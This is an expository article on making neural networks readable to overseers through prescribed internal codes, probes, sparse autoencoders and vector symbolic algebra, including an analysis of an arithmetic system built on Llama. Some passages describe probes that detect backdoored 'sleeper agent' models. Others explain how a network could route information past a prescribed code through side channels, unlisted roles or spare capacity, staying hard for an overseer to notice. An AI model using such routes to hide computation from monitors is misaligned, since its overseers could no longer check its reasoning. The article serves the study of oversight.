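# Training neural networks to use a prescribed internal code so that overseers can read them

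## Why fix a network's internal code in advance

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Ordinary training sets a target only for the output, so the numbers in between can encode information in any way that lowers the error. People who later want to check the network's reasoning, for instance whether its answer about a patient depended on the patient's sex, have to work out that encoding themselves.

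Some researchers have proposed fixing part of a network's internal code in advance. The designers choose a structure, called a *prescribed code*, for the network's internal numbers and impose it through the architecture or training. Some proposals use a fixed algebra to pack a sentence's parts into one list of numbers, or give each underlying factor of the data its own place. Others allow only entries from a finite list, force most numbers or connections to zero, or insert a layer of variables with human names (a concept bottleneck). In each case, the researchers hope that an overseer, whether a person or a monitoring program, could read the network's internal state directly. Whether this hope is reasonable depends partly on how hard it is to decode that state without a prescribed code.

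### Hidden states and the residual stream

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each layer then updates every token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a *hidden state*.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, describe the updating as a running sum. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position by itself. Both add their results to what is already there. Leaving aside some rescaling, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

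$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the terms in the bracket are the outputs of layer $k$. This sum is the *residual stream*. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless something cancels it, so a code that governs only part of the stream leaves the rest free to carry other things.

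After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state by a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary to get a score, or logit, for that token. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The training loss is the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of picking at random among seven tokens. Raising the loss by 0.1 raises perplexity by about 10%. If a prescribed code weakens a language model, its loss and perplexity will usually increase.

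The loss depends on hidden states only through the network's output probabilities, so many different hidden states would give the same loss. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying an invertible linear transformation to a network's word vectors, and its inverse to the weights that follow, changes the coordinates completely but leaves the model's outputs the same. The residual stream can be transformed in the same way, so there is no reason to expect its 500th number to mean anything in particular.

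### Superposition

Researchers often treat a *feature*, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of hidden states instead of a single coordinate. They measure the feature's strength by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that direction. If there are no more features than dimensions, the directions can all be perpendicular, so measuring one feature doesn't pick up the others. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more features than they have dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular.

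Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so a fully active feature makes each neighbour look 31 percent active. The network's nonlinearity can filter out some of this interference, and the remaining error does little harm because the features seldom occur together. Interference is easier to limit in larger spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

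Superposition makes a network hard for an overseer to read. Single coordinates mix unrelated features, a reading of one feature picks up traces of others, and if enough features are active at once, several different combinations could have produced the same vector. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when dimensions are plentiful. They also treat superposition as something that ordinary architectures permit and a different design could restrict. A prescribed code could be one way to restrict it. But if superposition lets a network fit many features into a limited width, a code that forbids it should either reduce capability or require extra width.

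### Reading a network after training

The alternative to a prescribed code is *post-hoc reading*, which means decoding the hidden states of a network trained without one. Its simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects hidden states, labels each one (for example, as French or not French), and fits a direction that separates the two groups. The probe's accuracy on new examples measures *decodability*, or how accurately one can read a given piece of information from a hidden state.

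The main complaint against probes is that a network may not *use* the information they decode. A network uses a piece of information if its output depends on it. Testing this requires an *intervention*, which means changing part of the hidden state and observing what happens to the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. A probe on BERT's final hidden states could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then erased this information. They fitted a probe, removed everything along its directions from the hidden states, and repeated the process with new probes until no linear probe did better than guessing. BERT's accuracy at predicting the word went from 94.0 to 94.2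 percent, so its predictions did not depend on the information erased from its final hidden states, even though a probe had been able to decode it.

Detailed part-of-speech labels behaved differently. A probe read them with 90 percent accuracy, and erasing them cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94 percent to 12 percent. Some of that drop came from the amount removed, since the erasure took out 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing as many random directions lowered accuracy to 56 percent. For grammatical-dependency labels, removing random directions did nearly as much harm as the targeted erasure, so that result is little evidence of whether BERT uses those labels. The phrase-boundary result is easier to interpret because the erasure removed only 36 directions, though Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers. *Improving Causal Interventions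 in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later reproduced the experiments and found somewhat different numbers but the same overall pattern.

A probe also needs to know what it is looking for. *Sparse autoencoders* do not. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Its encoder produces a long vector $z$, mostly zeros, its decoder multiplies $z$ by a matrix $D$ whose columns are the directions, and training minimises

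$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in $z$, weighted by $\lambda$, which pushes most of them to zero. If hidden states are sums of a few features in superposition, the learned directions should match those features, and researchers then name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. In practice the match is unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe a direction for "starts with S" that fails to respond to the word "short" because a more specific direction for "short" activates instead. They also report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their directions.

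In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an autoencoder's high scores come from learning the right directions. They trained autoencoders on hidden states from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, along with restricted versions in which either the directions or the patterns that activate them stayed at or near random starting values. On whether a short description predicts when a direction activates, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. The restricted versions scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a known concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

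The directions in the strongest handicapped version were only partly random. Training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at 0.8 or above, which left 36 percent of the direction's squared length free for learning. With the directions completely frozen, the autoencoder accounted for 58 percent of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 85 percent for a fully trained one, and scored around 0.6 on editing facts, but it came close to full training on detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried accounted for 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

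The tests may be as much at fault as the autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the standard test suite and found two measures whose scores can fall as an autoencoder trains. The comparison above uses neither measure, but it does use the concept-detection test. Chanin calculates that when this test relies on a single direction, two scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The trained and handicapped autoencoders differed by 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues call their result a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Still, an overseer cannot conclude from good scores on these tests that the directions are the network's own.

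Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make a more general objection in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tracing all these failures to one cause: standard training does not require readable structure, so methods that assume it are looking for something nobody put there. The team has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it works at Guide Labs, which builds language models with prescribed concepts (Steerling-8B is its main example). The claim that nothing *guarantees* readable structure in an ordinary network seems right, but the stronger claim that the structure is absent goes too far. BERT's part-of-speech information was readable and, as far as the erasure test can show, in use, though no one had designed it in.

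Post-hoc methods are also defensible because many overseers need only a detector that raises an alarm at the right time, whether or not the model uses the information it detects. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built for "sleeper agents", language models deliberately trained to behave harmfully when the prompt contains a trigger. The detector was a single direction, the difference between average hidden states on contrasting prompts, such as answering yes or no to whether the model is doing something dangerous. It needed no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and a triggered input scored higher than a normal one more than 99 percent of the time. Probes also need little extra computation because they reuse values the model already computes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that scores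 every token while the model is still writing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the same shift from research diagnostic to working safety monitor.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend sparse autoencoders while accepting the negative results, including 113 detection tasks on which classifiers built on autoencoder features did not beat classifiers built on the raw hidden states. Those tasks all start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, but Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. That matters here because a list of concepts fixed before training cannot include a failure its designers did not foresee. Post-hoc reading also works on existing models and does not reduce their capability.

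With a prescribed code, an overseer could know where to look in the network and how to read what is there, for every input, without fitting a new decoder each time. The code would not guarantee that the network uses this information. A network can put readable information in the designated place and then compute its answer from something else, just as BERT encoded phrase boundaries that its predictions did not depend on.

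### Constraints in the loss and in the architecture

How much an overseer can rely on a code depends on how the designers impose it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make a network's output depend only on a set of named variables. Designers can add a penalty $\lambda q$ to the training loss, where $q$ measures how much the output changes when the named variables stay the same. Or they can build the network so that its final step receives only the named variables.

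A penalty can be used with almost any network, but it only encourages the property. Training balances the penalty against prediction error, so some violation may remain. The penalty also acts only on training examples, so the property may fail without any sign on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that worry an overseer most. A constraint built into the architecture holds for every input, including those unlike the training data, because the network cannot violate it.

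The architectural guarantee, though, covers only the property that the designers built in. Wiring can ensure that the output depends only on a variable labelled "fever", but it cannot ensure that the variable contains information about fever and nothing else. Designers normally use training on labelled examples for that, which has all the weaknesses of a penalty. Many designs therefore combine the two, so it is worth checking which of a design's claimed properties depend on the wiring and which on the loss.

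The proposals differ greatly, but three questions apply to all of them. The first is what becomes readable. A fair answer compares the code with a probe on an ordinary network of similar size, and tests whether the network uses the code, by intervening on it, as well as whether information can be decoded from it. The second is how much the code reduces performance, which may appear as higher perplexity, lower task scores, or the extra size and computing power needed to make up the difference. The third is how information can avoid the code. It may reach the output through a *side channel*, a path that does not pass through the code, or it may travel inside the code, in a variable that carries more information than its label indicates. Training for accurate prediction favours any such route that lowers the loss, so a code can look orderly while the computation that matters happens elsewhere.

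## Vector symbolic algebra: storing a structure in one vector and reading it back

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time had no systematic way to represent structured things such as sentences, which symbolic programs handle easily. Smolensky responded in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) with fixed arithmetic for packing a structure into a vector and recovering its parts, and other researchers soon proposed variants. This kind of prescribed code is now called a *vector symbolic architecture* (VSA). The packing and unpacking need no training, so anyone who knows the rules and the component vectors can work out what a vector contains.

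Adding vectors together records which features are present but loses which ones go together. Suppose "red", "blue", "circle" and "triangle" each have a vector, and an object is the sum of its features. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, points out that a red circle plus a blue triangle then gives the same total as a red triangle plus a blue circle. A VSA records which features go together by attaching each item, called a *filler*, to a slot in the structure, called a *role*. In "the dog chased the cat", the roles might be "subject" and "object", and their fillers "dog" and "cat".

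### Codes, bundling, binding and clean-up

The easiest version to calculate with is the bipolar form of Multiply-Add-Permute, a scheme Ross Gayler introduced in 1998. Every role and every filler gets its own random code, a vector of $n$ coordinates, each independently set to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The dot product of a code with itself is $n$, while the dot product of two different codes is a sum of $n$ random signs, which averages zero and typically has a size of about $\sqrt{n}$. With 4,096 coordinates, that typical size is 64, which gives a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so the codes are nearly orthogonal. In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) generated 2,996 concept codes of this length for a post-hoc probe of language models and measured pairwise cosines of 0 ± 0.02. Superposition in ordinary networks relies on the same geometry, but here the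 designers choose the directions and keep a list of them.

*Bundling* adds several codes together. The sum has a high dot product with each of them and a low one with nearly all other vectors. A transformer's residual stream also sums the outputs of its layers, and *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets attention as a soft version of the rest of the algebra.

*Binding* attaches a filler $X$ to a role $A$ by multiplying their codes coordinate by coordinate, written $A*X$. The product looks like a random code, nearly orthogonal to both $A$ and $X$. It is also nearly orthogonal to $B*X$, the same filler in another role, so "dog as subject" and "dog as object" stay distinct in a bundle of bound pairs.

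*Unbinding* reverses this. Since $1 \times 1$ and $-1 \times -1$ both equal 1, multiplying by a code twice changes nothing, and $A*(A*X) = X$. With two pairs in the bundle, a second term comes along:

$$A*(A*X + B*Y) = X + A*B*Y$$

The last term is crosstalk from the other pair, and it resembles a random code. The reader removes it by *clean-up*, which means taking the dot product of the unbound vector with every filler code on a list and choosing the filler with the highest result.

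### An example with eight coordinates

Let $A$ and $B$ be the codes for "subject" and "object", and $X$ and $Y$ the codes for "dog" and "cat".

| Vector | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| $A$ | (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1) |
| $X$ | (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1) |
| $A*X$ | (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1) |
| $B$ | (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1) |
| $Y$ | (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1) |
| $B*Y$ | (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1) |
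| $A*X + B*Y$ | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |

Multiplying the bundle by $A$ to find the subject gives (0, 0, −2, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0). The dot product of this vector with $X$ is 4 and with $Y$ is −4, so clean-up correctly returns "dog". Multiplying the bundle by $B$ leaves it unchanged, because $B$ has +1 in both positions where the bundle is nonzero. The dot products are then −4 with $X$ and 4 with $Y$, so clean-up correctly returns "cat".

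The margin is smaller than it looks. Without crosstalk the correct filler would score 8 each time, but here crosstalk happens to halve that score. Eight coordinates are too few for random codes to be nearly orthogonal (the cosine between $X$ and $Y$ is −0.5), so real systems use hundreds or thousands.

### How many pairs fit in one vector

Suppose a bundle $S$ holds $k$ pairs, with roles $R_1, \dots, R_k$ and fillers $F_1, \dots, F_k$. Unbinding with $R_1$ and scoring the correct filler gives

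$$(R_1*S)\cdot F_1 = n + \sum_{i=2}^{k} (R_1*R_i*F_i)\cdot F_1$$

The $n$ is the signal. Each of the other $k-1$ terms is a sum of $n$ random signs, with mean zero and variance $n$. The terms are independent, so their variances add up to $(k-1)n$, and the noise has a typical size of $\sqrt{(k-1)n}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{(k-1)n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{k-1}}$$

With $n = 4{,}096$ and $k = 17$, the signal is 4,096 and the noise is $\sqrt{16 \times 4{,}096} = 256$, a ratio of 16. Clean-up fails only if a wrong filler scores higher than the right one. Wrong fillers score around zero, with a typical fluctuation of $\sqrt{17 \times 4{,}096} \approx 264$, because all 17 pairs act as noise for them. The right filler's average lead over a wrong one is about 11 times the typical fluctuation in the difference between their scores, so a misreading is very unlikely even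 with thousands of candidates.

Experiments agree with the formula. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) bundled pairs drawn from 1,000 random codes and measured how many coordinates each of several schemes needed to recover 99 percent of the items. The bipolar scheme needed about 490 for 15 pairs, a ratio of about 5.9. At that ratio, 4,096 coordinates would hold nearly 120 pairs. But at 99 percent accuracy, about one filler in every bundle would be misread, which is less tolerable in a safety check than it may be in a search engine.

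Rounding each sum in the bundle to +1 or −1 raised the number of coordinates needed to 780. The rounded bundle has the same form as the original codes but loses the size of each sum. In the example above, six of the eight coordinates would have to be rounded at random. For large bundles, rounding is expected to multiply the number of coordinates needed by $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, which is close to the measured 1.59.

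Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang proved in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023) that, for unrounded bundles, the number of coordinates sufficient to test reliably what a bundle contains grows in proportion to the number of stored items but only logarithmically with the number of tests. Running many more tests on the same bundle therefore requires few extra coordinates. Counting the items two bundles share is harder, and their bound for an exact count grows with the product of the bundles' sizes.

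### Tensor products and circular convolution

Crosstalk is the price of squeezing every pair into the same $n$ coordinates. Smolensky's original scheme doesn't squeeze. It binds a filler $f$ to a role $r$ with the *tensor product* $f \otimes r$, a grid containing every coordinate of $f$ multiplied by every coordinate of $r$, and a structure is the sum of these grids. To read role $i$, one multiplies the sum by an unbinding vector $u_i$, chosen so that its dot product with $r_i$ is 1 and with every other role is 0:

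$$\left(\sum_j f_j \otimes r_j\right) u_i = \sum_j f_j\,(r_j \cdot u_i) = f_i$$

This recovers the filler exactly, without crosstalk, so no clean-up is needed. Such unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This limits the number of roles to the number of coordinates in a role vector. A reader who unbinds with $r_i$ itself also gets traces of the other fillers, in proportion to how much their roles overlap with $r_i$.

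In the simplest case, each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The tensor product is then a row of registers, one per role, each holding a filler. This can be compact for a flat record, since 17 roles and fillers of 100 coordinates take 1,700 numbers. But when structures contain other structures, each further level of nesting multiplies the size by 17, to 28,900 numbers and then to 491,300. If roles and fillers all have 4,096 coordinates, a single role-filler pair takes about 16.8 million numbers.

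Plate's *holographic reduced representations* keep the size fixed. They compress the grid by adding up its entries along wrapped diagonals, an operation called circular convolution. For a role $c$ and a filler $x$ with three coordinates each, the first coordinate of the result is

$$t_0 = c_0x_0 + c_2x_1 + c_1x_2$$

and the other two follow the same pattern with the subscripts moved round. Unbinding uses a similar operation, circular correlation, whose first coordinate is $c_0t_0 + c_1t_1 + c_2t_2$. Multiplied out, this contains $x_0$ times $(c_0^2 + c_1^2 + c_2^2)$, plus terms in which different coordinates of $c$ multiply each other. Plate draws the coordinates of his codes at random with mean zero and variance $1/n$, so the squares add up to about 1 and the mixed products average zero. The result is roughly $x_0$, but only roughly, and even a single pair comes back with some noise.

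The bipolar scheme compresses the same grid more drastically, by keeping only its main diagonal.

| Scheme | Binding | Size of a bound pair | Size after binding a third vector | Unbinding one pair | Unbinding from a bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Every product of coordinates | $n^2$ | $n^3$ | Exact | Exact, if roles are linearly independent |
| Holographic | Circular convolution | $n$ | $n$ | Approximate | Noisy |
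| Bipolar | Coordinate by coordinate | $n$ | $n$ | Exact | Noisy |

In Schlegel and colleagues' experiment, the two compressed schemes performed almost equally, with 520 coordinates for the holographic one and 490 for the unrounded bipolar one. Neither is as exact as the tensor product. According to *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (Qiu, 2023), the tensor product is the most compressed representation of its kind that allows error-free unbinding and detection, so a designer who wants a smaller one has to accept errors.

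The compressed schemes have the advantage of nesting. A bundle has the same length as a single code, so a whole sentence can fill a role in another. Plate tested this with 512-coordinate vectors. When he unbound the agent of "eat" from the vector for "Mark ate the fish", Mark scored 0.62 and the runner-up, John, scored 0.47. John scored well because Plate had built both names partly from a shared "person" code. Plate then made that sentence the object of another, "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". When he unbound the eater directly from the larger vector, Mark still scored highest, but only by 0.27 to 0.23. Cleaning up the inner sentence first gives a more reliable reading, provided that sentence is on the list.

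Both multiplications also cause a problem with nesting. Because the order of the factors makes no difference, "the subject of the object" and "the object of the subject" get the same code. In the bipolar scheme, a role nested inside itself cancels out, since $A*(A*X) = X$. The usual remedy, the "permute" in Multiply-Add-Permute, is to shuffle the coordinates in a fixed way at each level and undo the shuffle when reading.

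### What an overseer must hold

To read a bundle, an overseer needs the codes for the roles and possible fillers, and the rule the designers used to combine them. The codes take little storage because a program can regenerate them from a random seed. The combining rule matters because an overseer who knows that the vector is a sum of role-filler pairs can read one role at a time. Without the roles, the simplest method is to try every combination. With 3,000 codes, there are about 9 million ordered pairs and 27 billion ordered triples. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) describes a faster search method called a resonator network.

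The filler list names what the algebra finds and, as Kleyko and colleagues observe, also determines what counts as noise. In the eight-coordinate example, unbinding with $A$ gives $X$ plus the crosstalk $A*B*Y$, which is (−1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1). If that vector were the code for "horse", it would score 4, the same as "dog". The two would tie in any number of dimensions because $X$ and the crosstalk have equal weight in the sum, so only the list determines which one is the answer. A randomly drawn code will almost never equal such a product, but there is no such assurance when a network learns its own codes.

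Plate stated that the list must contain every item the system can produce. Suppose a network instead puts an unlisted filler, $Z$, in a role the overseer knows. With 4,096 coordinates, 17 pairs and 3,000 listed fillers, every listed filler gets only a noise score, and the highest will typically be around 900. An overseer who simply picks the highest-scoring filler will report an item that isn't there. A genuine filler scores about 4,096, so a threshold at half that score easily separates the two cases. The overseer then learns that nothing on the list fills the role. An empty role gives much the same result. In Plate's simulation, asking what John ate in the sentence "John ate" produced a top score of 0.07.

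To tell the two apart, the overseer can rebuild the bundle from the recovered items and compare it with the original, as Kleyko and colleagues suggest. If the bundle is a plain, unrounded sum and the overseer has read the other 16 pairs correctly, subtracting them leaves exactly $A*Z$, and multiplying by $A$ gives $Z$. The overseer would then have the unknown code without knowing what it means. Unbinding a tensor product gives $Z$ directly, because it doesn't use a filler list. The subtraction, however, works only if the hidden state contains just the bundle. If a network only approximates the code, the remainder contains the unknown filler mixed with everything else in the state.

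An unlisted role is harder to notice. If the network adds an eighteenth pair under a role that isn't on the overseer's list, the noise on the correct filler's score rises only from 256 to 264, and the overseer can still read every listed role correctly. The overseer would detect the extra pair only by comparing the bundle with a rebuilt one or by running a search that starts from the fillers.

The algebra also leaves most of the vector's capacity unused. Plate estimated that three pairs drawn from 1,024 items contain slightly less than 60 bits of information, which he stored comfortably in 512 floating-point numbers. At 32 bits each, those numbers can hold 16,384 bits. The roles and fillers account for less than half a percent of that, and the algebra doesn't prevent a network from using the rest.

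## Transformers trained to write into a vector symbolic code

An overseer needs the role codes and a list of possible fillers to read a VSA vector. The first transformers with built-in VSA operations provided neither, because their designers wanted better reasoning or more efficient computation and let training choose the vectors. A more recent system fixes the codes in advance and uses them to connect an existing language model to ordinary arithmetic programs.

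### Early networks with built-in binding

Each attention head in a transformer compares a query vector from one position with a key vector from every position. It returns an average of the positions' value vectors, weighted by how well each key matches the query. *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) adds a role vector to each head. Its model, the TP-Transformer, binds the head's result to the role by multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate, then adds up the bound pairs from all the heads.

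The TP-Transformer was trained on the Mathematics Dataset, which has 56 kinds of question ranging from arithmetic to calculus. With 49.1 million weights, it answered 81.9 percent of new questions within the training range correctly, against 79.5 percent for an ordinary transformer with 44.2 million. On questions outside that range, the scores were 54.7 and 53.3 percent. Part of that lead came from the TP-Transformer's larger size. A version with 43.0 million weights still beat the ordinary transformer within the training range, with 80.5 percent, but fell behind it outside the range, with 52.0 percent. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports a much wider gap on mixed arithmetic, about 83 against 61 percent, but there the TP-Transformer had trained for more than twice as many steps.

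The TP-Transformer's architecture fixes how it binds but not what its roles mean. To interpret the roles, Schlag and colleagues collected role vectors from 128 problems, sorted them into 20 clusters and looked at where each cluster appeared. One marked the last digit of numbers in a numerator, and another the last digit of numbers in a denominator. This is still post-hoc interpretation, but of role vectors instead of hidden states.

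Ganesan and colleagues (2021) applied holographic codes to classification with several labels per item. *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Alam, Raff and colleagues, 2023) used them to rebuild attention and make it faster, since the computation ordinary attention requires grows with the square of the input's length. The paper's model, the Hrrformer, binds every key to its value, adds all the pairs into one vector and unbinds that vector with each query. The result is so noisy that when it was passed on directly, the network did no better than random guessing. The Hrrformer therefore compares the result with the original values, turns the similarities into weights and passes on the weighted values.

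In a test of malware detection from raw bytes, the Hrrformer was the most accurate of the attention models compared and could handle inputs of 131,072 bytes. On the Long Range Arena, a set of long-input tasks, it came close to the best accuracy and trained up to 280 times faster. But it does little to help an overseer read the model, because training determines the keys and values, and the model uses the bundle only to set the attention weights. The content bypasses the bundle.

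### Attaching a fixed code to a language model

Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, started from a list of known codes. They chose holographic vectors with 2,048 coordinates for the digits, the place values, eight types of arithmetic problem, and labels for the parts of a question. The question "What is 842 mod 910?", which asks for the remainder after dividing 842 by 910, then has the code

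$$x = N_1 \circledast (H \circledast \mathbf{8} + T \circledast \mathbf{4} + O \circledast \mathbf{2}) + N_2 \circledast (H \circledast \mathbf{9} + T \circledast \mathbf{1} + O \circledast \mathbf{0}) + P \circledast \mathbf{mod}$$

Here $\circledast$ is circular convolution, $N_1$ and $N_2$ label the two numbers, $H$, $T$ and $O$ stand for hundreds, tens and ones, and $P$ labels the problem type.

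The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, keeps its original weights, and a separate *encoder* learns the code. The encoder is a single matrix that converts the hidden state of the prompt's last token (4,096 numbers) into the vector $x$. Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained an encoder for each of the model's 32 layers and chose layer 17, where the error was lowest. In earlier layers, attention has not yet gathered the whole question into the last token. In later layers, they suggest, the model's intermediate results make the question harder to pick out.

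When the model reaches layer 17, the system encodes the hidden state and unbinds the problem type. If the result matches one of the eight known types with a similarity above 0.8, the system unbinds the six digits, passes the two numbers to a Python function for that type, and writes the answer as a new holographic vector. A second matrix, the *decoder*, turns this vector into something the language model can take in. The system then averages it with the original hidden state:

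$$h_{\text{final}} = 0.5\,h_{\text{decoder}} + 0.5\,h_{\text{original}}$$

The remaining layers run as usual and produce the answer token. Dhanraj and Eliasmith first trained the decoder to reconstruct hidden states from their encoded versions. Those states represent a question, but the decoder has to provide an answer, so they trained it further to raise the probability of the correct answer token.

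As a way of reading the model, the encoder amounts to a set of linear probes. With $W$ as the encoder matrix and $h$ as the hidden state, the score for "the second number has 9 hundreds" is

$$(N_2 \circledast H \circledast \mathbf{9}) \cdot (Wh) = \left[W^{\top}(N_2 \circledast H \circledast \mathbf{9})\right] \cdot h$$

The bracket on the right doesn't depend on the input, so the score is the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed direction. Sixty such directions cover the digits and eight cover the problem types. The algebra puts these scores in a form that a program can query, but a linear probe could already read the same information. Dhanraj and Eliasmith similarly conclude that a linear encoder can succeed only if the model already keeps the numbers and the operation separable.

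The readings were accurate. The encoder always identified the type of problems it had trained for, and it misread 0.5 percent of ones digits, 1.2 percent of tens and 0.6 percent of hundreds. If the errors are independent, it misreads at least one digit in about 4 percent of questions.

### The arithmetic scores

Each test question used two random numbers from 0 to 999. Dhanraj and Eliasmith kept only the last three digits of any longer result so that the answer would fit in one token. They compared their system with the unmodified model, with the same model told to reason step by step, and with LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

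| Task | Unmodified | Step by step | LoRA | With VSA and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 | 98.7 |
| Multiplication | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 95.6 |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 | 94.2 |
| Least common multiple | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 87.3 |
| Square, then modulo | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 | 58.9 |
| Bitwise AND | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 91.2 |
| Bitwise XOR | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 99.4 |
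| Bitwise OR | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 97.6 |
| Addition (not in training) | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 | 98.2 |
| Integer division (not in training) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 97.4 |

The paper's headline claim is that its method solves 15.4 times more problems than step-by-step reasoning or LoRA. That figure is the average of the ratios for the eight trained tasks, so a few very low baseline scores raise it greatly (on XOR, 99.4 divided by 1.1 is 90). The method's average score is 2.9 times that of step-by-step reasoning and 4.4 times that of LoRA.

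The comparison is also uneven, because Python does the arithmetic in one column and the language model does it in the other three. A model that writes out a call to the same Python functions would be a more informative baseline, but Dhanraj and Eliasmith did not test one. LoRA had one pass through the training data, while the encoder and decoder had 1,000 passes before the final round. LoRA's scores also depend heavily on the set-up. It got 46.5 percent on addition in this version of the paper but 1 percent in an earlier version, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025).

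The method's two matrices add only about 17 million weights to a model with 8 billion. The method also worked on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, where the average over all ten tasks rose from 24.3 to 80.5 percent.

### Reading several tokens at once

A single matrix applied to a single token works poorly when prompts are worded in different ways. In *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding*, Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2026) replaced the matrix with a small transformer that takes the hidden states of every token in the prompt as input. When each task had several phrasings and there was little training data, average accuracy was 93.1 percent with this encoder, compared with 53.6 percent with the matrix. The encoder also performed better on numbers with four and six digits.

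Dhanraj's master's thesis, *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (2025), describes the new encoder in detail. It has four layers and is about the same size as the matrix it replaced, with 9.4 million weights against 8.4 million. It misread an average of 0.03 digits per three-digit number, compared with 0.59 for the matrix. It worked best at layer 2 of the language model instead of layer 17.

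For an overseer, the change of layer matters more than the gain in accuracy. At layer 2, Llama has barely begun to process the question, and the encoder uses its own attention to find and combine the numbers, so its output is closer to a parse of the prompt than to a readout of anything Llama has computed. A stronger decoder can raise accuracy by doing more of the computation itself.

### Does the model rely on the readable copy?

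Llama alone got 1.1 percent of the multiplication problems right, so when it gets 95.6 percent right, it must be using the answer that the decoder inserts.

The result is narrower than it may seem. The readable vector contains the two numbers and the operation, all of which an overseer could read in the prompt. Only Python uses that vector, and Llama receives only the decoded answer. Llama also still has two side channels, in the sense used here. Halving the original hidden state removes no information from it, so Llama keeps its own version of the question. The system also changes only the last token, so later layers can still use attention to fetch the numbers from the tokens where they first appeared.

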